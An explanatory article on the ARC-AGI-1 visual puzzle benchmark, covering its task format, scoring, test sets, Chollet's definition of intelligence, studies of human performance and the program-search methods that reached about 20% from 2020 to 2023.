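# The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus: visual puzzles on which AI trailed ordinary people from 2019 to 2024

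## What are the puzzles, and what were they built to measure?

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus is a collection of 1,000 visual puzzles that François Chollet, a software engineer then at Google, introduced in 2019 as a test for artificial intelligence. Each puzzle shows a few small grids of coloured squares beside the grids they turn into. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Most people can solve most of the puzzles. AI systems mostly failed at them until December 2024, although language models could by then write working code and pass professional exams.

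Harder versions followed in March 2025 and March 2026, and the original is now called ARC-AGI-1. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, the usual term for a machine with the breadth of human ability. ARC Prize, an organisation that Chollet founded with the entrepreneur Mike Knoop, has run a contest on the puzzles since 2024 and maintains all the versions.

### The format

Each puzzle, called a task, consists of several demonstration pairs, each an input grid with its correct output grid, and at least one test grid without an answer. Tasks come with no written instructions. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide*, a task has two to ten demonstration pairs, typically three, and one to three test grids, typically one. A grid can have up to 30 by 30 cells, each in one of ten colours. The output can differ in size from the input, so the solver may also have to work out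 its dimensions.

The task files store the puzzles as lists of digits from 0 to 9, each assigned an arbitrary colour. People normally see coloured squares, while a program receives rows of numbers.

The public task 0ca9ddb6 shows how this works. The digits below follow geometor's *004 • History*, an online log of an attempt at the task. A dot stands for a black cell (0 in the file), 1 for blue, 2 for red, 4 for yellow, 6 for magenta, 7 for orange and 8 for light blue.

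```
Pair 1
input                    output
. . . . . . . . .        . . . . . . . . .
. . . . . . . . .        . . . . . . . . .
. . . . . . . . .        . 4 . 4 . . . . .
. . 2 . . . . . .        . . 2 . . . . . .
. . . . . . . . .        . 4 . 4 . . . . .
. . . . . . . . .        . . . . . . 7 . .
. . . . . . 1 . .        . . . . . 7 1 7 .
. . . . . . . . .        . . . . . . 7 . .
. . . . . . . . .        . . . . . . . . .

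Pair 2
input                    output
. . . 8 . . . . .        . . . 8 . . . . .
. . . . . . . . .        . . . . . 4 . 4 .
. . . . . . 2 . .        . . 7 . . . 2 . .
. . 1 . . . . . .        . 7 1 7 . 4 . 4 .
. . . . . . . . .        . . 7 . . . . . .
. . . . . . . . .        . . . . . . 7 . .
. . . . . . 1 . .        4 . 4 . . 7 1 7 .
. 2 . . . . . . .        . 2 . . . . 7 . .
. . . . . . . . .        4 . 4 . . . . . .
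```

In pair 1, the red and blue cells stay where they are. Yellow cells appear at the red cell's four diagonal neighbours, and orange cells appear directly above, below, left and right of the blue cell. Pair 1 could also mean that the upper cell always gets the diagonal pattern and the lower one the cross, whatever their colours. Pair 2 rules this out, because a red cell near the bottom has the same yellow corners as a red cell near the top, so the pattern depends on colour. The light blue cell in the top row gets no pattern.

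The task has a third pair, whose input can serve as a test grid if the solver covers the output. It contains a red cell, a blue cell and a magenta cell. Magenta appears in neither of the other pairs. The red and blue cells follow the rule already found. The solver has to make a small guess about the magenta cell, which probably behaves like the light blue one, since nothing in the examples suggests a decoration of its own.

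```
Pair 3, treated as a test
input                    answer
. . . . . . . . .        . . . . . . . . .
. . . . . . . . .        . 4 . 4 . . . . .
. . 2 . . . . . .        . . 2 . . . . . .
. . . . . . . . .        . 4 . 4 . . . . .
. . . . . . . . .        . . . . . . . . .
. . . . . . 6 . .        . . . . . . 6 . .
. . . . . . . . .        . . . 7 . . . . .
. . . 1 . . . . .        . . 7 1 7 . . . .
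. . . . . . . . .        . . . 7 . . . . .
```

This matches the published output, and the same procedure works for the task's real test grid.

### The scoring rule

An answer counts only if its dimensions and every one of its cells are correct. On the grid just solved, a program that returned the input unchanged would have 73 of 81 cells right, about 90%, and would score zero. A solver who saw the orange cells as a filled three-by-three block around the blue one would get four corner cells wrong and also score zero. Some teams track the share of correct cells while they develop a system, according to ARC Prize, but that share doesn't affect the official score.

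The solver gets two attempts at each test grid (three under Chollet's original rules), and one correct attempt is enough. One reason for allowing more than one attempt is that a few examples can fit more than one rule. *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (2025), which treats the tasks as image problems, includes a task in which blue lines extend across the grid and some red boxes turn blue. The demonstrations do not show whether a box changes only when a line passes through it or whenever a line touches it. The paper's system tried one rule in each attempt. A second attempt also helps a system that has failed to decide between two candidates, so scores can be somewhat higher with two attempts than with one.

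### Why some of the tasks are secret

The 1,000 tasks fall into four sets, which differ in difficulty and in who gets to see them.

| Set | Tasks | Who sees them | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public training | 400, easier | everyone | learning the format and the basic notions |
| Public evaluation | 400, harder | everyone | developers' own testing |
| Semi-private evaluation | 100, harder | companies whose models take the test through a commercial interface | testing commercial models |
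| Private evaluation | 100, harder | no one outside; systems run on them offline | the contest |

ARC Prize elsewhere puts the size of the corpus at 800 tasks, which is the number in the two public sets.

The public tasks are on the internet with their answers. A developer can train a system on them deliberately, and a language model trained on web pages may learn them by accident, so a correct answer might be a memory of the solution. ARC Prize also warns that developers who repeatedly adjust an algorithm and check its score on the evaluation tasks gradually fit it to those tasks, even if it never trains on them. Looking through the evaluation tasks during development has a similar effect, because the developer starts to build in whatever those particular tasks need.

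Keeping the private tasks offline deals with most of this, but it excludes the largest commercial models, which run on their owners' computers and can only be tested by sending them the tasks. ARC Prize added the semi-private set in mid-2024 to test these models, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper on the second version. Those tasks are unpublished, but they have passed through companies' servers, so some risk of leakage remains.

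A percentage score on ARC-AGI-1 means little without knowing which set of tasks it comes from. The public training tasks are easier than the three evaluation sets. ARC Prize only began calibrating evaluation sets against each other with the second version of the benchmark, so a difference of a few points between scores on two of the earlier evaluation sets may come from the tasks rather than the systems.

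### Skill that money can buy

Chollet introduced the corpus at the end of *On the Measure of Intelligence*, a long paper that is mostly an argument about what AI researchers had been measuring. They would pick an activity that takes intelligence in people, such as chess, and build a machine that was good at it. A person's skill at chess is some evidence of general ability, because they learned the game with the same mind they use for everything else. A chess program's skill is not, because its builders can write their knowledge of chess into it or let it practise on millions of games, and the finished program may be unable to play draughts. ARC Prize later wrote that developers with unlimited training data or unlimited built-in knowledge can "buy" as much skill as they like, which hides how well the system generalises.

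Older visual puzzles in AI research allowed a system to gain skill by training on huge numbers of similar examples. Raven's Progressive Matrices, a psychological test from the 1930s, typically show a three-by-three grid of figures with one missing, which the test-taker picks from up to eight options. The rules come from a fairly short list (a shape rotates, the number of dots grows by one), so software can generate endless new matrices. In 2018, David Barrett and colleagues at DeepMind generated over a million. Their best network chose correctly about 63% of the time when the new matrices resembled the ones in training. Its skill hardly extended beyond them. When features such as size or colour took values outside the training range, its score fell to about 17%, compared with 12.5% for blind guessing.

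Bongard problems, which the Soviet computer scientist Mikhail Bongard published in 1967, are harder to mass-produce. Six drawings on the left share some property that six drawings on the right lack, and the solver has to say what it is. Bongard's hundred or so problems are too few to train a network on, and a computer cannot easily grade an answer in words. Researchers later generated thousands of similar problems and asked the solver only to choose which side a new drawing belongs on, which guessing gets right half the time. Both changes made the problems much easier to train for.

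Chollet made his tasks by hand, without a generator that a developer could copy, and aimed for a different rule in each one. The solver has to construct the answer, which makes guessing useless because a nine-by-nine grid in ten colours can be filled in 10 to the power of 81 ways.

### The definition and the formula

If skill can be bought, Chollet reasoned, a measure of intelligence has to take account of the price. The intelligence of a system, in the sentence of his that ARC Prize quotes, is "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". Two systems may be equally good at something, and the more intelligent of them is the one that needed less help to get there. A simplified version of his formula looks like this:

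```

value × generalisation difficulty
intelligence = average over tasks in scope of ---------------------------------

priors + experience
```

The terms have these meanings:

- Scope is the range of tasks over which one wants to judge the system.
- Value is a weight for how much the evaluator cares about skill at a given task.
- Generalisation difficulty is the part of the solution that the training examples do not supply. Take the shortest program that does best on those examples. If it already copes with every new case, the difficulty is 0. If it is no help at all with new cases, the difficulty is 1.
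- Priors are the part of the solution that the system contains before it has learned anything, whether its designers or evolution put it there.
- Experience is the relevant information that the system receives while it learns. Data that tell it nothing new about the solution do not count.

Chollet defines the last three using algorithmic information theory, a branch of mathematics that measures the information in something by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. He divides each quantity by the length of the shortest program that solves the task, which makes them all plain numbers that can be combined in one fraction. The full formula also averages over the courses of training that might bring a system to the required skill.

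Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6, so a test of skill alone would score them equally. Both start with priors of 0.1, but one needs experience of 0.2 and the other 0.5. With the value weight set to 1, the fraction is 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.2) = 2 for the quicker learner and 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.5) = 1 for the slower one.

Nobody can apply the formula to a real system, since no general method exists for finding the shortest program that does a given job. It is more useful as a guide to what a fair test has to control. It may also not cover everything people mean by "intelligence". In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue written in reply to Chollet, one speaker doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion of intelligence" comes down to efficiency in acquiring skills, but accepts that such efficiency is one manifestation of it. That weaker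 claim is enough to make the corpus worth having, but not to make an ARC score a measure of intelligence as a whole.

### How much of this a score captures

The design of the corpus follows the formula fairly closely. To keep priors equal, Chollet tried to make tasks that presuppose only what psychologists call Core Knowledge, notions people have from birth or early childhood. His list includes objects that hold together and persist, agents that pursue goals, counting with small numbers, and elementary geometry such as symmetry, containment and direction. Language and school learning are supposed to be irrelevant. In task 0ca9ddb6, for example, the solver has to see a coloured cell as an object and tell its diagonal neighbours from its side neighbours. To limit experience, Chollet gave each task only a handful of demonstrations. The evaluation tasks use rules that the solver has not practised,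 and the hidden ones are unknown to the developers as well, so solving them requires some generalisation.

The score is the percentage of correct answers. In the formula's terms, it measures skill but not the prior knowledge and training behind it, and nobody measures how much of a system's preparation was specific to such puzzles. A score of 40% is reported the same way even if the system's builders wrote a library of grid operations into it or trained it on a million imitation tasks. Because the test tasks are secret, builders can't give a system the answers, but they can still prepare it for that kind of task.

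This makes low scores easier to interpret than high ones, at least in one respect. The puzzles should require only concepts a child has, so when a system with enormous experience does badly, lack of experience is unlikely to explain the score. The system may still have trouble with the format, such as reading a picture as rows of digits. When a system does well, it is again unclear whether its skill comes from extensive training or from an ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

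Chollet acknowledged several of these gaps in 2019. He wrote that the corpus did not quantify how difficult the generalisation in each task was, that all-or-nothing marking was crude, and that no one had yet shown that a good score predicted success at anything else. He also knew that his formula measured efficiency only in terms of information, and that efficiency could also be defined in terms of computation, time or energy.

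The percentage of tasks solved does not show how much computation a system used, and this became the most important of these omissions once people began testing language models. Here, a base language model means a neural network that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and that answers directly. Given a task as rows of digits, it starts writing the output grid at once. A reasoning model is a language model trained further to produce a long chain of thought, a written series of intermediate steps, before it answers. It can propose a rule, check it against the demonstration pairs and drop it if it fails. Test-time compute is the computation a system uses while solving a task, as opposed to during training. Writing a longer chain of thought increases it, as does running a model many times on one task and submitting the most frequent answers.

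## How well do ordinary people do?

Ordinary people solve an average of 60% to 84% of the grid puzzles when given two or three attempts per task, depending on who takes the test and which tasks they get. ARC Prize also quotes human scores of 98% and 100%, but those count a task as solved if anyone in a group solved it.

### Who took the tests

In *ARC Prize 2024*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) report that the first two testers scored 97% and 98% on the 100 private tasks of ARC-AGI-1, and that between them they solved all 100. Two people are too few to show how the public would do.

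Psychologists at New York University later tested larger groups through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short online jobs for pay. Johnson, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Fast and flexible*, recruited 95 workers and gave each of them ten tasks from a pool of 40. The workers solved 83.8% on average, and the most common score was ten out of ten. (The paper's abstract has an average of 80%, but the results section gives 83.8% per task and 8.38 out of ten per person.)

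The 40 tasks were fairly easy. The researchers drew them from the public training set and left out tasks with outputs larger than 15 by 15 cells. The program that won the first ARC contest in 2020 solved 57.5% of them, compared with about 20% of the hidden tasks, though its author could also have studied the public tasks beforehand, which may explain part of the gap.

The best evidence on ARC-AGI-1 comes from *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024), which tested 1,729 workers across all 800 public tasks. For the second version, ARC Prize ran its own tests in a conference room, mostly in San Diego, between November 2024 and May 2025.

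| Study | People | Tasks | Attempts | Pay | Average solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021, online | 95 | 40 public training tasks, 10 per person | 3 | $7.50 | 83.8% |
| 2024, online | 783 | 400 public training tasks, usually 5 per person | 3 | $10 | 76.2% |
| 2024, online | 946 | 400 public evaluation tasks, 5 per person | 3 | $10 | 64.2% |
| 2024–25, in person | 407 | candidates for ARC-AGI-2, as many as fitted into 90 minutes | 2 | $115–150, plus $5 per solved task | about 60% |

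The online workers could also earn a $1 bonus if they solved one task, which the researchers picked at random, and explained it adequately.

The evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1 are clearly harder for people than the training tasks, but LeGris and colleagues could not establish why. The evaluation outputs are larger, averaging 235 cells against 136 for the training outputs, but within the evaluation set people did no worse on large grids than on small ones. The researchers suspect that the rules are harder to spot. For example, people had trouble laying two sections of a grid over each other and combining them by a logical rule. In the 2021 study, the hardest tasks tended to involve logic, rotations or flips. Tasks that took more words to describe also tended to have lower success rates (a correlation of −0.50).

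The averages are inexact because not everyone finished. In the 2024 study, 242 of the 946 people given the evaluation tasks quit early. The average would fall from 64.2% to 55.9% if they had failed everything they skipped, and rise to 68.9% if they had solved it all. LeGris and colleagues consider both assumptions unrealistic.

Both averages probably understate what the same people could do with more time and a reason to keep trying. The online workers earned nearly the same whether they were right or wrong, and 16.7% of those on the evaluation tasks solved none. The people in San Diego earned $5 for each puzzle they solved, but with only 90 minutes they could earn more by skipping a hard puzzle than by persisting with it. *ARC-AGI-2* counts any task that a participant viewed for more than five seconds as an attempt, so many skipped puzzles count as failures.

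Reported averages for ARC-AGI-2 also vary. The 60% comes from ARC Prize's launch announcement (2025), which gives it as the average for the semi-private evaluation tasks. In the paper, participants solved 8,277 of the 13,405 test grids they attempted, or 62%, but that includes many tasks that ARC Prize later dropped. For the tasks ARC Prize kept, the paper gives an average of 66% when every attempt counts equally and 75% when every task does. The higher figures probably include easier tasks from the public training set. Occupation, programming experience and mathematical background had no clear relationship with how well people did.

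### The average tester and the panel

ARC Prize's statement that people can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2 refers to panel solvability, the share of tasks that at least one or two people in a group solve. The score of the average tester, the share that a typical participant solves, can be much lower. Suppose five people try the same five tasks:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
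| Person A | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | 60% |
| Person B | – | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | 60% |
| Person C | – | – | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 60% |
| Person D | ✓ | – | – | ✓ | ✓ | 60% |
| Person E | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | ✓ | 60% |

Three people solve each task, so the panel scores 100% even if a task counts only when at least two people solve it. No one on the panel scores more than 60%. A machine that solves four of the five tasks scores 80%, which is at least 20 points above every person in the table but 20 points below the panel.

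In ARC-AGI-2, the panel score is 100% by construction. ARC Prize gave each candidate task to nine or ten people on average and discarded every task that fewer than two of them solved. Where a task had several test grids, a person only needed to solve one of them to count. Some quite difficult tasks can pass such a filter. If only one person in five is able to solve a task and ten people try it, the chance that at least two succeed is

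1 − 0.8¹⁰ − 10 × 0.2 × 0.8⁹ ≈ 0.62.

The panel figure for ARC-AGI-1 is more informative, because the tasks already existed and nobody removed the ones that people failed. About ten people tried each of the 800 public tasks. At least one person solved the task in 790 cases, and at least three did in more than 90% of cases. Although no one person achieved these scores, they are good evidence that the puzzles are fair, in that an ordinary person can find the intended rule.

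LeGris and colleagues distinguish performance (what people typically do under particular conditions) from competence (what people can do in principle). They describe their averages as the performance of a paid internet worker at a given rate of pay. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) applies the same distinction to people and reasoning models on ConceptARC, a related set of puzzles.

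The average tester is a fairer comparison for a single machine than a panel is, because a panel gets credit for a task if any member solves it. Pooling raises machines' scores too. The best entry in the 2020 contest solved 20% of the private tasks, but *ARC-AGI-2* reports that 49% were solved by at least one team.

Whether a system counts as "human-level" can depend on which human figure it is compared with. In *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2024) wrote that their combined system approached human-level performance on ARC. None of the top entries ARC Prize listed on its open leaderboard for 2024 exceeded 63% on the public evaluation tasks, a score near the average tester's and more than 30 points below the panel's.

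ARC Prize's launch table for ARC-AGI-2 lists panel scores of 98% on ARC-AGI-1 and 100% on ARC-AGI-2, and average scores of 64.2% and 60%. It labels all four as two-attempt scores, but 64.2% is the average that LeGris and colleagues found with three attempts. Their average with two attempts is 60.2%, so the average tester did about equally well on both versions, although different people took the tests under different conditions. The 98% also matches their finding that 97.8% of the evaluation tasks were solved by at least one person within two attempts, but ARC Prize's label for the panel score requires two people.

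### Where the 85% threshold came from

When ARC Prize opened its contest in June 2024, it offered $600,000 to the first team to reach 85% on the private evaluation set. It initially described that target as average human performance on the public evaluation set, then acknowledged that this was wrong because published studies had tested people only on the public training set. The 85% figure probably came from the 83.8% that Johnson and colleagues measured on their 40 smaller training tasks.

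Three months after ARC Prize launched, LeGris and colleagues estimated that people's average score on the evaluation tasks was about 20 points below the prize's 85% threshold. ARC Prize nevertheless kept that threshold for ARC-AGI-2.

An able person can probably reach 85% on ARC-AGI-1. The two original testers did so easily, and about a third of the online workers solved every evaluation task they tried, though most tried only five. The 85% target is reasonable for a prize, but a machine that misses it may still have done better than most people.

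### Wrong answers and second attempts

Many of people's wrong answers are partly right. Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with a task in which red and yellow shapes have to move into line with a blue one. People who failed usually drew the right shapes in the right colours and aligned them correctly in one direction. The winning program of 2020 also used the right colours, but it stretched some shapes badly, and one seemed to wrap around the edge of the grid. The researchers based this comparison on a few examples and did not find a good way to quantify the difference.

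LeGris and colleagues compared people with two AI systems from 2024. One, Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, read the grids as text and wrote an answer. The other used OpenAI's model GPT-4o to write about 8,000 small programs for each task and took a vote among their outputs. With two attempts, Claude solved 20.7% of a sample of 150 evaluation tasks and the GPT-4o system solved 42% of the full set. People averaged 60.2%.

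On several simple measures, the machines made tidier mistakes:

| Share of wrong answers on evaluation tasks | People | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong height or width | 26.5% | 10.3% | 8.3% |
| Copy of a grid already on the screen | 9.2% | 1.6% | 3.5% |

Most of the human copies reproduced the test input unchanged, and some of those may have come from people who had given up.

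Wrong answers with the right dimensions differed from the solution by about a fifth of the grid, for both people and machines. People's wrong answers differed from the machines' by about a quarter of the grid. LeGris and colleagues conclude that people and machines fail in different ways. That may well be true, but they do not report how much two people's wrong answers differ from each other, so it is hard to tell whether a quarter is a lot.

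People improved considerably when told that an answer was wrong. They solved 47.8% of the evaluation tasks within one attempt, 60.2% within two and 64.2% within three. The second attempt gave them a relative increase of about 26%, compared with 7% for Claude and 9% for the GPT-4o system. LeGris and colleagues take this to mean that people are better than these systems at correcting their own mistakes.

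Part of the difference comes from the procedure, though. When people made a second attempt, they knew that their first answer had failed, and for most of the study the software did not let them submit it again. The GPT-4o system chose all its answers in a single vote, so it did not get this help.

### Time and cost

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's paper on the third version, puts the average human solution time at about 30 seconds for a task from ARC-AGI-1 and about 300 seconds for one from ARC-AGI-2. Neither number fits the studies:

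| Tasks | Measured time | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 smaller training tasks, ARC-AGI-1 | 3 min 6 s | average per task |
| All public training tasks, ARC-AGI-1 | 4 min 19 s | average per attempt |
| All public evaluation tasks, ARC-AGI-1 | 6 min 39 s | average per attempt |
| Candidate tasks, ARC-AGI-2 | 2 min 12 s | median for a solved task |

For ARC-AGI-2, the paper on that version also gives an average of 2.7 minutes, still only about half of 300 seconds.

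The measured times are not really comparable, so they are weak evidence that the older tasks take longer. The online workers had no time limit and had to describe their solutions in words, which may have added to their times. Building a large grid with a mouse is also slow. When LeGris and colleagues counted only the longer pauses between actions, and only for tasks that people solved, they got 1 minute 6 seconds of thinking per attempt on training tasks and 1 minute 37 seconds on evaluation tasks. In the 2021 study, people waited 36 seconds on average before their first action. The 30 seconds in ARC Prize's account may be closer to the time needed to see an easy rule than to the time needed to produce the answer.

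ARC Prize reports that paying people cost $17 per task for ARC-AGI-2. Most of this reflects the way it recruited them. It paid $115 to $150 just for attending, partly because only 70% of those who registered turned up. ARC Prize believes that $2 to $5 per task is closer to what human work on the puzzles has to cost. The online studies support this lower range, since $10 for five tasks is $2 per task, or about $3 per correct answer at a success rate of 64.2%. The 2021 study paid 75 cents per task. For its 2025 contest, ARC Prize limited machines to roughly $2.50 per task.

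The launch table lists the same cost, $17, for the average tester and the panel, although a panel needs several people on every task. If $17 pays for one person's work on a task, the nine or ten people who typically tried each task would cost $150 to $170. A machine that costs $20 per task would then be slightly more expensive than the average tester but far cheaper than the panel.

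## Why did program search reach 20% in 2020 and then slow down?

Program search reached about 20% in 2020 because many puzzles have short solutions, which a computer can find by trying combinations of hand-written operations. Progress then slowed because every extra step in a solution multiplies the number of combinations to try. The operations also could not express some puzzles' rules, so a faster computer would not have solved those puzzles.

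Program search means looking for a short program that turns every demonstration input into its output, then running it on the test grid. The programs are usually built from a domain-specific language, a set of hand-written grid operations such as "rotate" or "keep only the red cells". Chollet had expected a similar approach, suggesting that a solver "may take the form of a program synthesis engine" (quoted in Xu, Khalil and Sanner, 2022, *Graphs, Constraints, and Search for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*).

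### The 2020 contest

The first contest ran for three months in 2020 on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. It offered $20,000 in prizes and drew 913 teams, according to *ARC-AGI-3*. Johan Sokrates Wind, competing as icecuber, won with a score of 20.6% on the private tasks. No entry based on deep learning, the training of large neural networks, scored above 1%. One contestant used a simpler form of machine learning, fitting decision trees to tasks that involve cropping a grid, and solved 7% of the private tasks.

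According to Weights & Biases' *Thoughts on the ARC benchmark*, the organisers had been confident that nobody would solve even 20 of the 100 tasks, and Wind solved 21. The same article points out that all 100 private tasks counted towards the leaderboard that teams could watch while they worked, and that there was no further hidden set for the final ranking. Teams could therefore fit their programs to the private tasks without seeing them, so the 20% may slightly overstate how well the programs would do on new tasks.

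### How icecuber's program worked

Wind wrote 42 grid operations, which come to 142 once the variants count separately (erasing a colour, for example, has one variant per colour). He arrived at them by solving ARC tasks by hand, as Xu and colleagues note. Each operation takes one grid and returns one grid. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee (2024), in *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning*, describe what the program does with them:

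1. It puts the colours into a standard form and guesses the size of the output grid.
2. It applies each operation to all the inputs of the task at once, including the test input. The result is a "piece", a set of candidate grids with one for each input. It then applies the operations to the pieces, making chains of up to four.
3. It merges duplicates. Turning a grid by 180 degrees twice gives back the original, so the program does not search any further from there. A task can still produce as many as 10 million pieces.
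4. It compares every piece with the demonstration outputs. If they all match, the piece already contains a candidate answer for the test grid.
5. If no piece matches, the program tries to assemble the output from several. It takes a random subset of the demonstrations, picks the pieces that best fit the cells still unexplained, and lays them over each other like transparencies so that as few cells as possible are wrong.
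6. It ranks the candidates with a rough measure of complexity and submits the top three, the number of attempts then allowed.

Task 0ca9ddb6, the puzzle with yellow corners around red cells and orange crosses around blue ones, shows how much depends on the choice of operations. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee adapted a number of icecuber's operations for a language of their own. Three operations from their list look promising here: keep a single colour, draw a border around an object in blue, and recolour everything. Around the red cell in pair 1, they produce this:

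```
keep red     draw border     recolour yellow     needed
. . .        1 1 1           4 4 4               4 . 4
. 2 .        1 . 1           4 . 4               . 2 .
. . .        1 1 1           4 4 4               4 . 4
```

The program can take the red cell in the middle from the input grid when it lays pieces over each other. But the ring has four extra yellow cells, on its sides. Laying it over the input corrects four cells and spoils four others, so pair 1 still has eight wrong cells. A ring around the blue cell gets the sides right and the corners wrong.

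Suppose the library also contains one operation that marks only a cell's diagonal neighbours and another that marks only its side neighbours. Keeping red, marking the diagonals and recolouring them yellow takes three steps. The orange crosses also take three steps. Laying both results over the input reproduces every demonstration, and the light blue and magenta cells correctly get no marks around them because no step selects them.

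The task is easy with those two operations, and someone who had just solved it by hand would probably think of adding them. The operations would count as priors in Chollet's formula.

The runner-up worked similarly. According to *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023), it had 50 hand-written operations and searched for good chains of them with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the most promising candidates and varies them. The program solved 19 tasks. Wind doubted that his own program was a step towards general intelligence, and a member of the runner-up team wrote that nobody in the contest had found a "satisfying, AI-focused solution".

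### The cost of longer programs

If a library has *n* operations and a program is a chain of *d* of them, there are *n* to the power of *d* possible programs. The table applies this formula to a library of 150 operations, about the size of icecuber's, and a computer that checks a million programs a second, a speed chosen for illustration.

| Length of chain | Possible programs | Time to try them all |
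| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 22,500 | 0.02 seconds |
| 4 | about 500 million | 8 minutes |
| 6 | about 1.1 × 10¹³ | 4 months |
| 8 | about 2.6 × 10¹⁷ | 8,000 years |

Merging duplicates lowers the actual counts, but not enough to make searching chains of eight steps practical. A computer 150 times as fast could search chains only one step longer.

A larger library can make programs shorter, because one operation may replace three, but it also adds options at every step. Doubling the library from 150 to 300 operations multiplies the number of four-step programs by 16 and the number of eight-step programs by 256. Operations that combine two grids enlarge the search even more, because it can pair any piece with any other. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee credit much of icecuber's success to Wind's decision to leave such operations out of the search and combine grids afterwards.

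A search this shallow could still solve a fifth of the tasks because many of the rules are simple. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 82 approaches, puts the average depth of a transformation in ARC-AGI-1 at 1.3 steps. Those steps are probably larger than icecuber's, since one step might be "move each shape until it touches the wall".

The limits of a library of operations can matter more than the speed of the search. Ouellette (2024), in *Towards Efficient Neurally-Guided Program Induction for ARC-AGI*, found that the first version of a new language could express solutions to 29 of the 400 public evaluation tasks. No search in that language could have solved the rest. Even within the 29, two of the methods compared, both guided by a neural network, tended to fail when a solution needed more than five or six operations.

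Guiding the search makes longer programs possible. *Combining LLMs and Genetic Search for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) pairs a small language model with a genetic algorithm, using 41 operations and programs of 20 steps. There are roughly 10³² such programs, so the system can search only a tiny fraction of them, 8,000 at a time.

### From 2021 to 2023

Brute-force search over hand-written operations remained the dominant approach for three years after the Kaggle contest. Lab42, a Swiss AI organisation, then held two contests, the ARCathons of 2022 and 2023, each with $100,000 in prizes. According to *MADIL* (Ferré, 2025), Michael Hodel won the first with brute-force search, but most systems of this type scored under 10%, with icecuber's the notable exception.

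In March 2023 Hodel described his own language in *Domain-Specific Language for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*. He wanted it to be expressive enough to solve any ARC task, but with few operations, each useful for many tasks. According to *Summer of ARC-AGI Part 1*, by the start-up Agemo, it has 160 operations. To demonstrate the language, Hodel wrote programs in it that solve all 400 public training tasks.

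This is good evidence that a library of ordinary size can express most of the rules, at least for the easier tasks. But Hodel knew each rule before he wrote the program for it, while a computer has to find the program without knowing the rule. Many of Hodel's programs are also long, and *NSA* (2025), a paper on combining neural networks with search, warns that such programs may be too complex for current machine-learning models to generate.

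Other researchers wanted the computer to build the library itself, so they turned to DreamCoder, an existing system that alternates between solving tasks and learning from its solutions. When the same fragment appears in several successful programs, DreamCoder adds it to the library as a new operation, so a chain of four steps may later count as one. It can also train a neural network to guess which operations a new task needs. In principle, this deals with both problems, because programs get shorter and the search tries fewer of them.

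DreamCoder had modest results on ARC. Simon Alford and colleagues at MIT gave it five basic operations and 36 training tasks about symmetry and simple geometry. It solved some of them and invented useful operations. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee later gave it a better neural network and a much larger language, and it solved about three times as many tasks as the earlier version. But the larger language was again a long list of handwritten operations, some of them adapted from icecuber's. A system that starts with very few operations solves too few tasks to have much to learn from, which may be why a fully learned library never caught on.

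Alford and colleagues (2021), in *Neural-guided, Bidirectional Program Search for Abstraction and Reasoning*, also tried searching from both ends, forwards from the input and backwards from the output. In the ideal case, two searches of depth four meet in the middle and find an eight-step program after about a billion candidates instead of 2.6 × 10¹⁷. But many grid operations can't be run backwards. A cropped grid, for instance, doesn't show what was cut away. Alford and colleagues found that the two-way search did better than their baselines, but called the progress on ARC incremental.

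Xu, Khalil and Sanner reduced the search by treating a grid as a set of objects and ruling out programs that conflicted with the demonstrations. Their system did about as well as icecuber's on a subset of tasks about moving and changing objects, but that subset excluded most of the corpus.

According to ARC Prize, the best score on the private set was 33% at the end of 2023. (Vahdati and colleagues write that no approach exceeded 20% before 2024, but they cover 25 documented approaches, and icecuber had already scored 20.6%.) The team MindsAI reached 33% by training a neural network further on each new task. *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025) describes the method and reports that it helped win the 2023 ARCathon. Deep learning, which had scored almost nothing in 2020, had therefore overtaken program search by the end of 2023.

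### Half of the private tasks

Two results suggest that program search could solve more tasks than its slow progress implies. The 2020 teams together solved 49% of the private tasks, more than twice the winner's score. A later brute-force entry reached 40% by itself. That was unusually high, since Vahdati and colleagues found that unguided search rarely exceeds 30%, but the entry used the same general method. The number of possible programs had not shrunk, so the gain must have come from better operations, better pruning, more computing time or some mixture of these.

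A combined system could not quite have reached the 49%, because its hundreds of programs would often have proposed different answers to a task, and it would have had to choose three without knowing which was right. Smaller combinations did work. The first- and third-placed programs together solved 29 of the 100 tasks, and an ensemble by Hodel solved 31. Both results come close to the 2023 record and needed little that was new.

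Part of the obstacle after 2020 was therefore the work of collecting enough operations in one program. *Hey Pentti, We Did (More of) It!* (2025) quotes an interview in which Chollet said that, given the right language, "extremely crude, basic, brute force program iteration can solve ARC at human level". Hodel's hand-written solutions make this plausible, but nobody has shown it on the private tasks. Finding the right language is also hard, because its designer has to anticipate the rules of unseen puzzles.

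The 49% suggests a weakness in the test. Chollet designed the corpus so that skill prepared in advance would not be enough, yet the 2020 contestants could between them solve about half of the private set, and most of their successful programs learned nothing from one task to the next. The visible leaderboard may have helped them, and with so many entries, a few tasks were probably solved by luck. Even so, many of the private tasks must have had rules short and familiar enough for at least one contestant's library to cover. A system could score 30% or 40% by solving mostly such tasks, and that score would be little evidence of how well it handles anything new.

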